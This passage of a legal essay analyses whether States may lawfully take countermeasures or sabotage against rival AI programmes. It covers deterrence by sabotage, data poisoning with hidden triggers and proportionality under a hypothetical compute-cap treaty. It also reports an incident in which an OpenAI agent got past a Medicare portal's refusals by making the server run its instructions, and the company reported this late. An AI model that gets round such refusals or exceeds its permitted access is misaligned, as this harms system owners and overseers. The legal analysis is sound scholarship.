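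A breach still causes some injury before any material harm occurs. In the 2015 judgment, the Court referred to the "non-material injury" that Costa Rica had suffered from Nicaragua's breaches, a kind of moral damage. On its own, such injury would justify only a modest response.

A court's remedy is a poor measure of what is at stake while a breach continues. By 2015 the judges had estimates of how much sediment the road had put into the river and could see that the danger had not led to significant harm. A State facing another State's programme has no such figures if nobody has assessed it, partly because the assessment is missing. Satisfaction also repairs a past injury, whereas countermeasures may aim to end a continuing breach. The Court wrote in the climate opinion that the obligation to stop a continuing breach applies "irrespective of the existence of harm".

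A government might open a laboratory for deadly viruses near its border and refuse to assess the risk or tell its neighbour anything about it. If the laboratory closes after twenty years without an accident, a court will probably only declare that the government broke the law. That would not mean the breach was trivial while the laboratory was open. During those years the neighbour could not judge the danger or ask for better precautions, which mattered far more than it would have if the government had built a road in the same way.

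This reply shows persuasively that the declarations in the river cases do not limit countermeasures, but it does not show how much more a State may do. As with the lost assurance about Iran's programme, the neighbour's injury is the loss of information and of a chance to be heard. The viruses make that loss serious, but the possible epidemic is not itself the injury. The Court's flexible approach to compensation does not help either. The Court may exceptionally award a global sum when the extent of environmental damage is uncertain, but the claimant must first show that there was damage, as in the Naulilaa arbitration.

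It is also somewhat unclear who may take countermeasures. The Court held that the duty to protect the climate is owed to the international community as a whole, so any State may demand that a careless State stop and offer guarantees of non-repetition. A State that is not itself injured cannot claim reparation for itself, and the Court did not say that it could take countermeasures. A State may struggle to show that a breach specially affects it when the danger is shared by everyone and no harm has yet occurred. The States most exposed to an accident, such as the neighbour of the virus laboratory, would have the best claim.

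Finally, the duty limits what a countermeasure can demand. The International Law Commission gave States likely to suffer harm a right to take part in managing the risk, but not to veto the activity. It added that failure to take preventive measures does not make the activity itself unlawful. The neighbour may therefore press for an assessment, consultations and proper precautions, but may not insist that the laboratory close if adequate care would make it acceptably safe. Destroying the laboratory would go well beyond what the other government was obliged to do. If an assessment showed that no available precaution could contain the viruses and the government continued the work anyway, the breach would be much graver, and the neighbour could reasonably demand that it stop.

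## A rival AI programme that breaks no treaty

Suppose State B trains ever stronger AI systems in data centres on its own soil. No treaty limits what it may build, and it has attacked nobody. State A fears that B's developers will lose control of a system that does terrible damage worldwide, or that they will keep control and B will permanently dominate every other State. The two fears raise different legal questions because domination would be B's policy, whereas a loss of control would be an accident.

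A is considering sabotage. To defend it as a countermeasure, A first has to find an obligation that B has broken.

### Sabotage as self-defence

The idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction comes from "Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang. They expected powerful States to threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed about to endanger their survival, and wanted to make that threat a stable deterrent.

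Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer the paper's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. One State might then pull far ahead within months or years and develop weapons that undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrent. People would supervise very little of this research, which also raises the risk that no State could control the result.

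Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is self-defence rather than aggression. In their view, a bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and threatening to sabotage it can be a "proportionate and justifiable response".

This reply relies on a looser idea than the legal test for self-defence, which requires an armed attack that has begun or is imminent. Hendrycks and Khoja write instead of an imminent threat to a State's existence, and B may be months away from a system that could defeat A without having decided to attack. The reply is still easy to sympathise with, because it would be strange to call A the aggressor for objecting if B really were about to gain the power to disarm everyone else.

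They also use "proportionate" differently from Article 51. They compare the sabotage with the power B is trying to gain, much as a lawyer assessing self-defence compares the force used with the force needed to stop an attack. Article 51 would require A to compare the sabotage with an injury it had suffered, and B has not yet injured A.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect norms to change as security officials come to understand the danger, and point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They may be right, and a change of attitude could eventually create a new customary obligation, but it would not make B's earlier research a breach.

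Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, restates the theory as three predictions and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones hold. The first is that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence (about 70 per cent). The second is that China would then sabotage American projects badly enough to delay them by at least six months (about 60 per cent), and the third is that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent). The probability of the whole sequence is therefore about 25 per cent. A could not use these figures to measure its injury, because they estimate what governments will believe and do rather than the chance of a catastrophe.

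Delaney lists possible acts of sabotage: cyberattacks on training runs and data centres, hiring criminals to cut cables or blow up buildings, assassinating leading researchers, missile strikes, and nuclear explosions. Article 50 would exclude most of these even if B had committed a breach, because bombs and missiles are force and assassination violates the right to life. Proportionality is a question only for the cyberattacks and perhaps the cable cutting.

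### Looking for a breach

Corn and Jensen's *"Attacking" Big Data* (2023) examines whether the United States could lawfully sabotage China's AI development. In a summary for the Lieber Institute, they conclude that this development is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack or a use of force against the United States.

The UN Charter also forbids threats of force, but B's research is not a threat in the legal sense just because it could produce a machine capable of disarming A. States regularly develop powerful weapons that alarm their neighbours. To make a threat, B would have to convey that it was prepared to use force unlawfully. If B's president announced that B would use the finished system against A unless A gave up an island, that would be a breach, and A could respond to it immediately. A's injury would then be the intimidation, which is serious but much smaller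 than the war it feared.

The prohibition on threats of force is more awkward for A than for B. A government that says it will bomb a data centre unless training stops is explicitly threatening force. If A has no right of self-defence, that threat may be the first breach in the dispute. B would then be the injured State and could take countermeasures against A.

A could also accuse B of prohibited intervention, which means coercing A in matters it may decide for itself. Corn and Jensen conclude that in most cases AI research does not meet this test. B's training runs may frighten A's government, but they leave it free to choose its own policy. Hendrycks and Khoja call the pursuit of dominance coercive, but they are mostly thinking of what a state could do once it had succeeded. If B later used its system to dictate A's foreign policy, the breach would be obvious, but by then A might be unable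 to respond.

Again, the rule fits A's conduct better. Corn and Jensen think that when one State corrupts another's data, the intended outcome matters most, and that an attempt to dictate the other State's actions may be coercion. Deterrence has this aim, since A wants B to give up a line of research on B's own territory. Anonymous sabotage with no demand attached would be harder to call coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja believe that even anonymous sabotage can deter, because a government can fear that somebody will wreck its project without knowing who. But if A later had to defend the sabotage as a countermeasure, the missing demand would count against it, as the secrecy of Stuxnet would have done.

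A's best argument is probably that B has breached its duty to prevent serious harm to other States. Because that duty concerns carelessness, the argument applies only if A fears an accident, not a deliberate attempt to dominate other States. If B has let a laboratory hand over its research to AI systems without assessing whether anyone could stop those systems, A could argue that B has already failed to take care. But it is unsettled whether the duty covers software and whether a State can breach it before harm occurs. Even a proven breach of this kind would hardly justify destroying the programme.

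A's own conduct might also weaken its case. If its laboratories run the same experiments with the same precautions, A will struggle to explain why B's precautions fall below the legal standard.

If A finds no breach, it could still plead necessity, though Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, calls this plea "narrow and contested". Under the Danube standard, a general fear of superintelligence would not be enough, and sabotage would have to be the only way to protect A. Delaney mentions two other ways A might protect itself. A State whose AI remains nearly as good as its rival's is unlikely to lose power, and a State worried enough to attack would probably agree to limit its own programme if its rival did the same. A would find it hard to plead necessity if it had never offered such a deal.

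A could lawfully refuse to sell B advanced chips if no agreement obliged A to sell them. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that the supply chains for the best AI hardware are fragile enough for powerful States to block them for months or years. A refusal might therefore hurt B's programme more than a cyberattack would.

### Sabotage that might break no rule

Corn and Jensen think no rule makes cyber sabotage wrongful in itself, so some sabotage, like espionage, may be lawful without any excuse. They suggest that carefully designed operations might therefore impede China's progress in AI without using force or intervening in its affairs, but add that they are not advocating this.

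They are particularly interested in data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a system's training data. Kurosaki mentions researchers who showed that an attacker could have poisoned parts of the datasets behind major AI models for as little as $60. A poisoned system may behave normally until a trigger appears, and standard safety training may fail to remove the hidden behaviour.

If Corn and Jensen are right, Article 51 never applies to such an operation. As long as the operation did not amount to force or prohibited intervention, A could do 5 million or 5 billion dollars of damage without having to weigh it against any injury. This result is odd, because a State that openly suspends a trade agreement after a proven breach must keep its response proportionate, while a State with no grievance could secretly do far more harm.

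States have used sabotage in peacetime. Corn and Jensen recall that in 1916 Germany destroyed two million tons of war materials in New York harbour, and that in the early 1980s the United States supplied the Soviet Union with tampered software that led to a major pipeline disaster. But these examples do not show that governments consider sabotage lawful. Kurosaki cites the International Court of Justice's *Nicaragua* judgment for the point that a breach does not by itself weaken a customary rule. A State would weaken the rule by claiming a right to act in this way, but States that commit sabotage usually prefer to deny involvement.

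Many governments would say that A had overlooked the rule that States must respect each other's sovereignty. Kurosaki reports that France and the African Union, which represents 55 States, hold that a State violates another's sovereignty whenever it accesses computer infrastructure on the other's territory without authorisation, even if it does no damage. Austria extended this approach to industrial espionage in 2024. On this view, A breaks the law as soon as it enters B's network, so it needs an excuse however careful the operation is.

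Most Western States accept that sovereignty is a rule in cyberspace but think a cyber operation violates it only if it causes physical damage or loss of functionality, or interferes with inherently governmental functions. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 study by experts convened by a NATO-accredited centre, takes the same view. Britain does not accept that sovereignty has yet become a separate rule in cyberspace. The United States has avoided a clear position, and said in 2021 only that a cyber operation may violate international law "in certain circumstances".

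Kurosaki explains these positions by what each State has to gain. Governments that mostly suffer intrusions want protection from them, while those with strong intelligence services want to be free to enter foreign networks. AI makes this choice harder for Britain and the United States, because they now have their own training data and models to protect. If a rival stole a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, the system would still work normally, so Britain would have no clear basis for calling the theft a breach. Without a breach, it could not take countermeasures.

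He thinks customary law is moving towards the French and African position. That is plausible, but his own account gives a reason for doubt. The practice of the States most affected matters a great deal in forming custom, which does not depend on a majority vote. The States with the most capable hackers would give up the most by accepting a strict rule.

The disagreement matters less for sabotage that achieves its purpose. Delaney counts only attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months. A system that sabotage has disabled for half a year has surely lost functionality, so most Western States would also regard the attack as a violation. Operations that have little effect are the most likely to fall outside every rule, but they would do little to relieve A's fear. Dormant poisoning is a harder case because the victim may be unable to prove any impairment until months or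 years later.

If poisoning training data breaks no rule, as A argues, then B may poison A's data too, and A will have no breach to respond to. Hendrycks and Khoja would be fairly comfortable with this, because their form of deterrence depends on rivals being able to disrupt each other's projects. Delaney suggests that people who favour this form of deterrence should not want AI companies to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity.

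If A's intrusion does violate B's sovereignty, B may take countermeasures for an injury that has already happened, including wasted computing time, corrupted data and the cost of checking everything the saboteurs might have touched. *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2024) describes discussions between Chinese and European legal experts in which the Chinese side wanted proportionality to reflect how each State perceives a harm. The Chinese experts noted that China values cyber sovereignty highly, while Britain does not recognise it as a rule. Their view has some merit, since the importance of an interest matters under Article 51. But if a State's perception of harm were decisive, the State that took offence most easily could respond most heavily.

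### Acting before the breach

A might admit that B has not yet broken any obligation but argue that B is about to. There is a reasonable case for allowing an anticipatory countermeasure here. Many lawyers accept that a State may use force in self-defence against an imminent armed attack, so it seems odd that it may not freeze a bank account to prevent an imminent breach of another kind.

The comparison with self-defence is imperfect because self-defence is a response only to armed attacks, which are rare and usually visible, while a State may take countermeasures against a breach of almost any obligation. If States could take countermeasures in advance, a government that wanted to suspend a trade agreement could easily justify doing so by predicting that its neighbour would exceed a fishing quota next year.

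Expert opinion is largely against anticipatory countermeasures. Chen and colleagues report that both sides rejected them, even when the breach is imminent, and even though the two sides disagreed about much else, including whether the law yet generally allows countermeasures in cyberspace. Dias's Chatham House study, *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (2024), takes the same view.

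Another reason is that the Articles treat countermeasures as a way to enforce the duties to stop a breach and repair the damage, and B has neither duty until it commits a breach.

Governments that have published their views mostly assume that a breach comes first. The Cyber Law Toolkit, an online guide, collects statements from 2019 to 2021 in its entry *Countermeasures*. The Netherlands and Switzerland allow a State to act without notice when it must prevent "further damage", which implies that some damage has already occurred. Israel cites the speed of cyber operations as a reason not to give notice, but not as a reason to act before a breach. Brazil questions whether customary law permits countermeasures at all.

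Germany says in its statement that a State may explore another's computer systems to find options for countermeasures and assess possible side effects, provided the reconnaissance itself meets the requirements for countermeasures. If B has committed no breach, A cannot rely on the German view even to explore B's network in preparation for sabotage.

Dias makes one exception, for cyber operations so fast and closely connected that one can treat them as a single wrongful act. Her example is an attack made up of many smaller attacks on the same database or website. Once it has begun, the victim may be able to respond to the part that has not arrived yet. She cites the Tallinn Manual, which Schmitt edited, and a 2021 British statement in support. To decide whether operations count as a single act, she would consider whether the same State is behind them and how closely they are related in time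 and cause.

The exception allows a State to respond to the continuation of a breach only after the breach has started. If B has used an AI system to break into A's ministries every night for a week, A might not have to wait for the eighth night before responding. But a series of lawful training runs, even if each is larger than the last, contains no wrongful act that the next run could continue. B's next training run would not become part of the same breach as the break-ins merely because both involved AI.

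A would also have trouble proving its case. According to the toolkit, the injured State must prove that the conditions for countermeasures exist, and tribunals tend to require "clear and convincing evidence". In practice this means showing that a claim is substantially more likely than not to be true. A government that gives B a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster is far from proving that B will break the law.

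Requiring a State to wait for a breach is open to serious objection when the breach and the catastrophe are the same event, because the State may not survive it. But this is a better reason to change the law, or to agree on limits that apply earlier, than to read the current law as already permitting countermeasures before a breach.

### An AI agent in a Medicare portal

A could also look for an injury that has already occurred. In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to the American company OpenAI broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister dated the incident to 18 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, dates it to early on 19 June, Australian time.

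OpenAI had assigned the agent to research medical spending. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. The portal, which researchers use for aggregated data, refused some of its requests. The agent then found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

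OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August but did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address for security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email until the next afternoon. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese expressed his government's "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive and criticised the delay.

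To take countermeasures against the United States, Australia would first have had to show that the United States was responsible. A State is responsible for a private company's conduct if, for example, it directed or controlled that conduct or later adopted it as its own. There is no sign that the American government was involved in the agent's research. Dias notes that a State may not take countermeasures against a private company merely because the company's conduct would have been wrongful for a State. Australia could not rely on the African Union's strict rule on sovereignty either, because that rule concerns unauthorised access by States.

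Australia could have argued instead that the United States failed to prevent the intrusion. Chen and colleagues discuss a similar problem, in which attackers control a server in a third country. The victim may take countermeasures against that country only if that country has itself committed a breach, for instance by knowingly letting others use its territory to violate the victim's rights. OpenAI says it did not learn of the Medicare breach until August, so it is hard to see how the American government could have known in June.

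A complaint about weak regulation would be more plausible. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could currently choose whether to report such incidents. But the duty to prevent harm applies to serious harm, and this incident caused very little.

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's Deputy Prime Minister, Richard Marles, called the hack's impact "relatively minor". The portal was non-sensitive, and the information the agent accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Australia also had to pay for an investigation, and the minister responsible asked for the data to be moved to a better-protected website. Even so, the injury was small. If the United States had been responsible, the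 lack of physical damage would not have ruled out countermeasures, but the European experts in Chen's group thought it could affect proportionality.

The gravity of the act would not have added much. OpenAI said its models had taken actions it did not intend, so the most plausible charge was carelessness. The company's delay of about four weeks after documenting the incident made matters somewhat worse.

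If the United States was responsible, Australia might have withheld some data it had agreed to share, until it received an explanation and better safeguards. Freezing American government assets or corrupting OpenAI's next training run would have been far out of proportion. Even without countermeasures, Australia obtained much of what it might have demanded. OpenAI apologised and announced an Australian task force (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament and described new security measures (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

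The Australian government responded mainly through its own law. In November 2026 it said it would create a regulator that could impose significant penalties. It also said it would require AI companies to report breaches and would consider changes to the criminal law. A State can ordinarily regulate companies that operate in its territory without having to justify this as a countermeasure.

Dias describes a ransomware campaign against Costa Rica in 2022 that did much more damage. It paralysed the tax and customs systems, cost exporters millions of dollars and kept health workers from seeing patients' records. Two criminal groups based in Russia demanded 25 million dollars. Few people fear that ransomware will end civilisation, but if a State had been responsible for the attacks, or for failing to stop them, Costa Rica could have justified a far heavier response than Australia could.

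A government worried about AI could fairly reply that the Medicare incident was a warning. Albanese said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", and an agent that ignores a refusal from a statistics portal might one day ignore one from a power station. The incident makes it harder for any government to claim that such behaviour was unforeseeable, and so strengthens the case for requiring precautions. But the larger harm it warns of is not part of the injury that Australia suffered. Under Article 51, a countermeasure would have to be commensurate with what the agent did to the portal, even if it had also made many experts more afraid of what would come next.

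The incident is also a limited warning, because the agent lacked the usual safeguards and the portal was an old system for which the government already had a better-protected alternative. It shows that an AI system can get around restrictions without being told to, which is worrying, but it provides little evidence about whether a future system could escape all human control or help one State dominate the rest.

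A large number of similar incidents would not solve the problem either. OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a review it began after its systems attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July, and AI agents had carried out several other recent intrusions. If one State were responsible for a dozen of them, each victim could count its own losses, and under Dias's reasoning closely connected incidents might count as a single breach, but a dozen stolen lists of file names would still be a modest injury.

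## A rival AI programme that breaks a treaty limit

If two States agreed to limit their AI programmes and one exceeded the limit, the other would have a breach to respond to. It would still have to decide how large its injury was, even though the catastrophe it feared had not happened. As of December 2026, the United States and China, which lead the world in AI, had not announced any binding limit on the systems they may train.

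### Talks without a limit

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House expected the talks to start by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China described them as a dialogue on risks and benefits. On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

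Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin unless a human was involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China's official news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said only that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few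 results* (2026) found no details of their contents or of when the two sides would negotiate them.

A State can bind itself orally, so the lack of a text does not settle whether the Shenzhen understanding is law. But a State that accused the other of breaking it would struggle to prove what the two presidents had promised. Even if proven, a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions would not limit how large a system either country may train. The voluntary White House accord with American AI companies creates no obligation between States. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* describes Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with AI supply chains, as resting on a non-binding declaration.

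The incident channel could produce an obligation sooner. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that the two countries might notify each other when an AI agent breaks into computers in either one. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to require notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If notification became binding, hiding an incident would be a breach. But the injury from the silence alone would probably be small, as with Uruguay's failure to notify Argentina about its pulp mills.

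### What the draft treaties would prohibit

Private researchers have gone much further than governments. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development, using principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The most detailed recent proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence until somebody can make it safe. The proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict AI training and research on improving AI systems.

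The proposal would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs above a hundredth of that. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about 500,000 dollars in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips.

Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous system, and they want to stop before development reaches that point. This is sensible, but it makes the injury from any single breach harder to measure. They estimate that gpt-oss-120B, which already existed when they wrote, took about five times the computing they would allow. A State could therefore exceed their limit fivefold and produce a model no more dangerous than one already in use.

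The same excess over the limit could produce a more capable system in later years. The proposal uses an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If that continued for two years, a run of a fixed size would achieve what had once taken nine times as much computing. The proposed restrictions on research are meant to prevent this, but inspectors would find them harder to check than any other part of the agreement.

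Enforcement would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If these failed, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. Scher and colleagues call their measures "proportionate to the risks", but they are comparing the treaty's burdens with the danger of having no treaty. States may accept such burdens for any reason, and Article 51 does not limit the burdens they accept.

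Their proposal is better on what to monitor than on the law of countermeasures. A related text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes itself as an illustration and acknowledges that its writers are not well versed in international law.

### An invented breach

This example and its figures are invented. States A and B belong to a treaty that caps the size of a training run and lets each inspect the other's data centres. B trains a system with five times the permitted computing and turns A's inspectors away. The system has not hurt anyone, but A demands that B comply, and B refuses.

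A is in a better position than the States that wanted to respond to Iran, because B has broken a mutual cap that also binds A, so A plausibly qualifies as an injured State. Suppose the breach costs A 10 million dollars a month, for inspectors who cannot do their work and for the extra monitoring A needs as a result. The treaty has no provision on how A may respond, and A is considering four options.

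| Response | Likely effect | Cost to B | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend B's right to inspect A's data centres | B can no longer check A's programme | Little money | A can readmit the inspectors at any time |
| Suspend trade commitments to B | B's exporters lose sales and may press their government to comply | Up to 100 million dollars a month | A can restore the commitments, but some exporters may have closed |
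| Interrupt one of B's computing clusters for two weeks | B's work stops and then resumes | 70 million dollars | The cluster works again, but B does not recover the time |
| Permanently destroy the trained model | B loses the system but keeps its staff, data and computers | 600 million dollars | None, unless B trains the model again |

Suspending B's inspection rights would match part of the breach almost exactly. But it might have little effect, since a government that turns inspectors away may not care much about sending its own. The main drawback is that nobody could then check either programme. A could readmit B's inspectors later, but they might never find out what A had done in the meantime. Any other States in the treaty would also lose some assurance.

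Trade measures are easier to adjust. A could suspend commitments worth 10 million dollars a month to B, wait, and increase the amount if it had good grounds. I assume that the commitments come from an agreement between A and B alone, so that the World Trade Organization's rules do not prevent the suspension.

The two-week interruption would cost B 5 million dollars a day in lost computing, a total of 70 million. It would have to avoid physical damage to comply with the ban on force. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique of deterrence by sabotage, points out that developers can restart from their last saved progress. In the tabletop exercises it describes, the United States and China slowed each other's projects through sabotage, but neither stopped the other. A might therefore gain only two weeks, which could still be worthwhile if A used the time to negotiate the return of its inspectors.

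Destroying the model would remove the direct product of the breach. A could argue, as one might about Iran's centrifuges, that B had no right to the model. A State that breaches an obligation must normally restore the situation that existed before the breach, so A could probably demand that B delete the model. But deletion by A would meet the same objection as other destructive measures, that it leaves B nothing to decide. B could also have kept a copy, or train the model again.

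Deletion would also destroy the best evidence of how dangerous the model was. If B later took A to court, A would have to defend the size of its response without being able to produce the model. Locking the model away under joint supervision would protect A almost as well and keep the evidence.

### Taking care not to make things worse

A might aim at one cluster and disrupt other services, because the same computers might run a hospital's records or serve companies in a third country. Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, argues that a State taking countermeasures should use every feasible precaution to reduce such harm. He writes about software that acts without prior human approval, but most of his argument also applies to operations that people control.

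He groups the precautions under four headings. Reconnaissance means learning what is connected to the target. Coordination means relying on more than one system, including one that monitors the first. The State should also help repair unnecessary damage, especially in third countries, and regularly review how its software performs. In the example, A would need to know who else depended on the cluster, be able to stop the operation early, and help restore any hospital service it interrupted.

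In return, Margulies would give a careful State a "margin of appreciation", or some leeway if the effects turn out larger than strict proportionality allows. He cites the approximate comparison in the Air Services award in support. Without this leeway, he argues, the State that breaks the law first gains an advantage. This fairly describes A's problem, since B can continue training while A checks its plans.

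Margulies acknowledges that a duty to take these precautions is still emerging in the law of countermeasures, but he thinks existing law already treats them as evidence of due care. His demand for reconnaissance before any breach would conflict with the strict view of sovereignty held by France and the African Union.

Such precautions protect against mistakes about the effects of the response, but much less against mistakes about the size of the injury. A could interrupt the right cluster, harm no bystander and repair everything afterwards, and still have acted on a greatly exaggerated fear of what B was building.

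### Lost treaty rights, gravity and principle

If A counts only its lost treaty rights and the cost of losing them, its injury is 10 million dollars a month. Suspending inspections is easily proportionate, and so are trade measures of about 10 million a month. The interruption would cost B as much as A loses in seven months, and destroying the model would cost B as much as A loses in five years.

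A court could check this calculation, but the calculation would suit a treaty that protects an economic interest, such as fishing. The cost of the inspectors' idle time has almost nothing to do with why their absence from B's data centres matters.

The result is more sensible if the assessment also includes the gravity of the breach and the "questions of principle" from Air Services. B exceeded the limit deliberately, it refused inspection, and the rule it broke exists to prevent mass death. If B suffers no consequences, other parties may also exceed the limit. These considerations could reasonably support trade measures worth several times A's monthly loss. They might also support the interruption before seven months had passed, particularly if milder pressure had failed.

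It is much harder to stretch them to cover destroying the model. In Air Services the losses on the two sides were similar in scale, whereas the model is worth five years of A's losses. But no rule fixes the permitted multiple, and a judge who thought the breach exceptionally grave might allow a larger one.

B trained at five times the limit, but the gravity of its breach depends at least as much on what it intended and concealed as on that ratio. A 10 per cent excess caused by a faulty meter would be a minor breach. Hiding an entire data centre could be worse than the fivefold excess, even if B had stayed just below the limit.

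B's refusal should also make some facts easier for A to prove. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice recognised that a victim State may be unable to get direct proof of events on territory that another State controls, so it let such a State rely more freely on inference, provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. A could use records of chip purchases and electricity use to infer the size of B's run, but it could not infer from B's refusal that the system would kill everyone.

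### Multiplying the probability by the loss

The third method counts the expected loss from the catastrophe. Suppose the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, and A thinks there is a one in 100 million chance that B's system will cause it:

8,000,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 80 expected deaths.

If A thinks the chance is one in 10,000, the result is very different:

8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 800,000 expected deaths.

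To compare these deaths with B's financial losses, A has to put a price on a life. American regulators use around 10 million dollars when they assess safety rules. At that price, 80 expected deaths come to 800 million dollars, which is more than the 600 million that destroying the model would cost B. The heaviest of the four responses is therefore proportionate by this measure even when the chance of catastrophe is one in 100 million.

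The break-even probability for destroying the model is about one in 133 million. At one in a billion, the expected loss is 80 million dollars, enough to justify the interruption but not the destruction. At one in 10 billion, it is 8 million dollars, and the interruption looks excessive too. Whether the law allowed these acts would therefore depend on differences in probability that nobody can detect. An airline can estimate the chance of a crash from millions of flights, but there is no comparable record for estimating the chance that an AI system will end the world.

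A government that wanted to destroy the model would hardly need to lie to justify doing so. It could put the probability of catastrophe at one in 10 million instead of one in a billion, and few people could show that it was wrong. If it also counted the people who would never be born, even smaller probabilities would be enough.

Limiting A to its own share of the loss, as James Crawford proposed for countermeasures generally, would not solve this. If A has 400 million people, a one in 100 million chance gives it 4 expected deaths, valued at 40 million dollars. That would rule out both the interruption and the destruction. But A could still justify the destruction by raising its estimate of that chance to one in 6 million.

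The argument for counting risk is stronger than these figures make it look. Someone forced to play Russian roulette has been wronged even if the gun does not fire, and B may have exposed A's people to a danger they never accepted. But anyone can work out the odds in Russian roulette, whereas here the most important number, the probability of catastrophe, is A's own estimate. It is reasonable to treat exposure to a serious risk as an injury and still reject a calculation that relies so heavily on the injured party's estimate.

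### Only the danger the breach added

Even if A knew the probability of a catastrophe, it could not attribute all of that risk to B's breach. The treaty allowed B to train systems up to the limit, so A had accepted any danger from permitted training. Suppose a run at the limit has a one in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and B's larger run has a one in 10,000 chance. The breach has added one in 20,000 to the risk, so A could attribute 400,000 expected deaths to it instead of 800,000. A would then have to defend its guesses at both probabilities and the difference between them.

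The added risk could be much smaller than that. If a State outside the treaty was about to train a similar system anyway, B's breach might only have brought the danger forward by a few months. The arbitrators in the beef dispute faced a milder version of this problem, since their figure depended on what Europe would have done if it had complied.

B's refusal to admit inspectors needs its own comparison. Keeping them out added to the danger if they would have found a fault and persuaded B to correct it, but added very little if they would only have confirmed the size of the run. A cannot know which is true without an inspection, which is a good reason for A to focus its demands on access.

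A's response could also create danger. If destroying the model carried a one in 200 chance of starting a war that killed 100 million people, the expected loss would be 500,000 deaths, more than the 400,000 expected from the breach. A government that weighs its injury by probability should weigh the harm its response may do in the same way. The WTO arbitrators who refused to count speculative losses at least avoided a dispute in which both sides relied on guesses about the probability and size of the harm.

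B could make the same claim about A's programme. While A complies with the treaty, B's fear does not entitle it to take countermeasures. But suppose A files a report three weeks late, which is a breach. If B may count the whole expected loss from A's programme as its injury, that one late report could justify destroying A's best model. Counting only the risk that the breach adds should prevent this, because a late report adds almost none, though B might claim that the report had hidden something.

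The danger is more serious if both States have exceeded the limit. Each could calculate that the other's breach had put hundreds of thousands of lives at risk, and claim the right to destroy the other's work. The proportionality rule is supposed to restrain self-help, but it would then allow both States to sabotage each other's programmes.

MIRI's low limit on unmonitored chips shows how this reasoning could support a large claim over a small breach. A company that kept 17 H100s in a warehouse could put its government in breach if the government failed to act. If the chance of catastrophe were one in 100 million, a rival could claim an injury of $800 million over hardware that cost about $500,000.

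### How far the experts disagree

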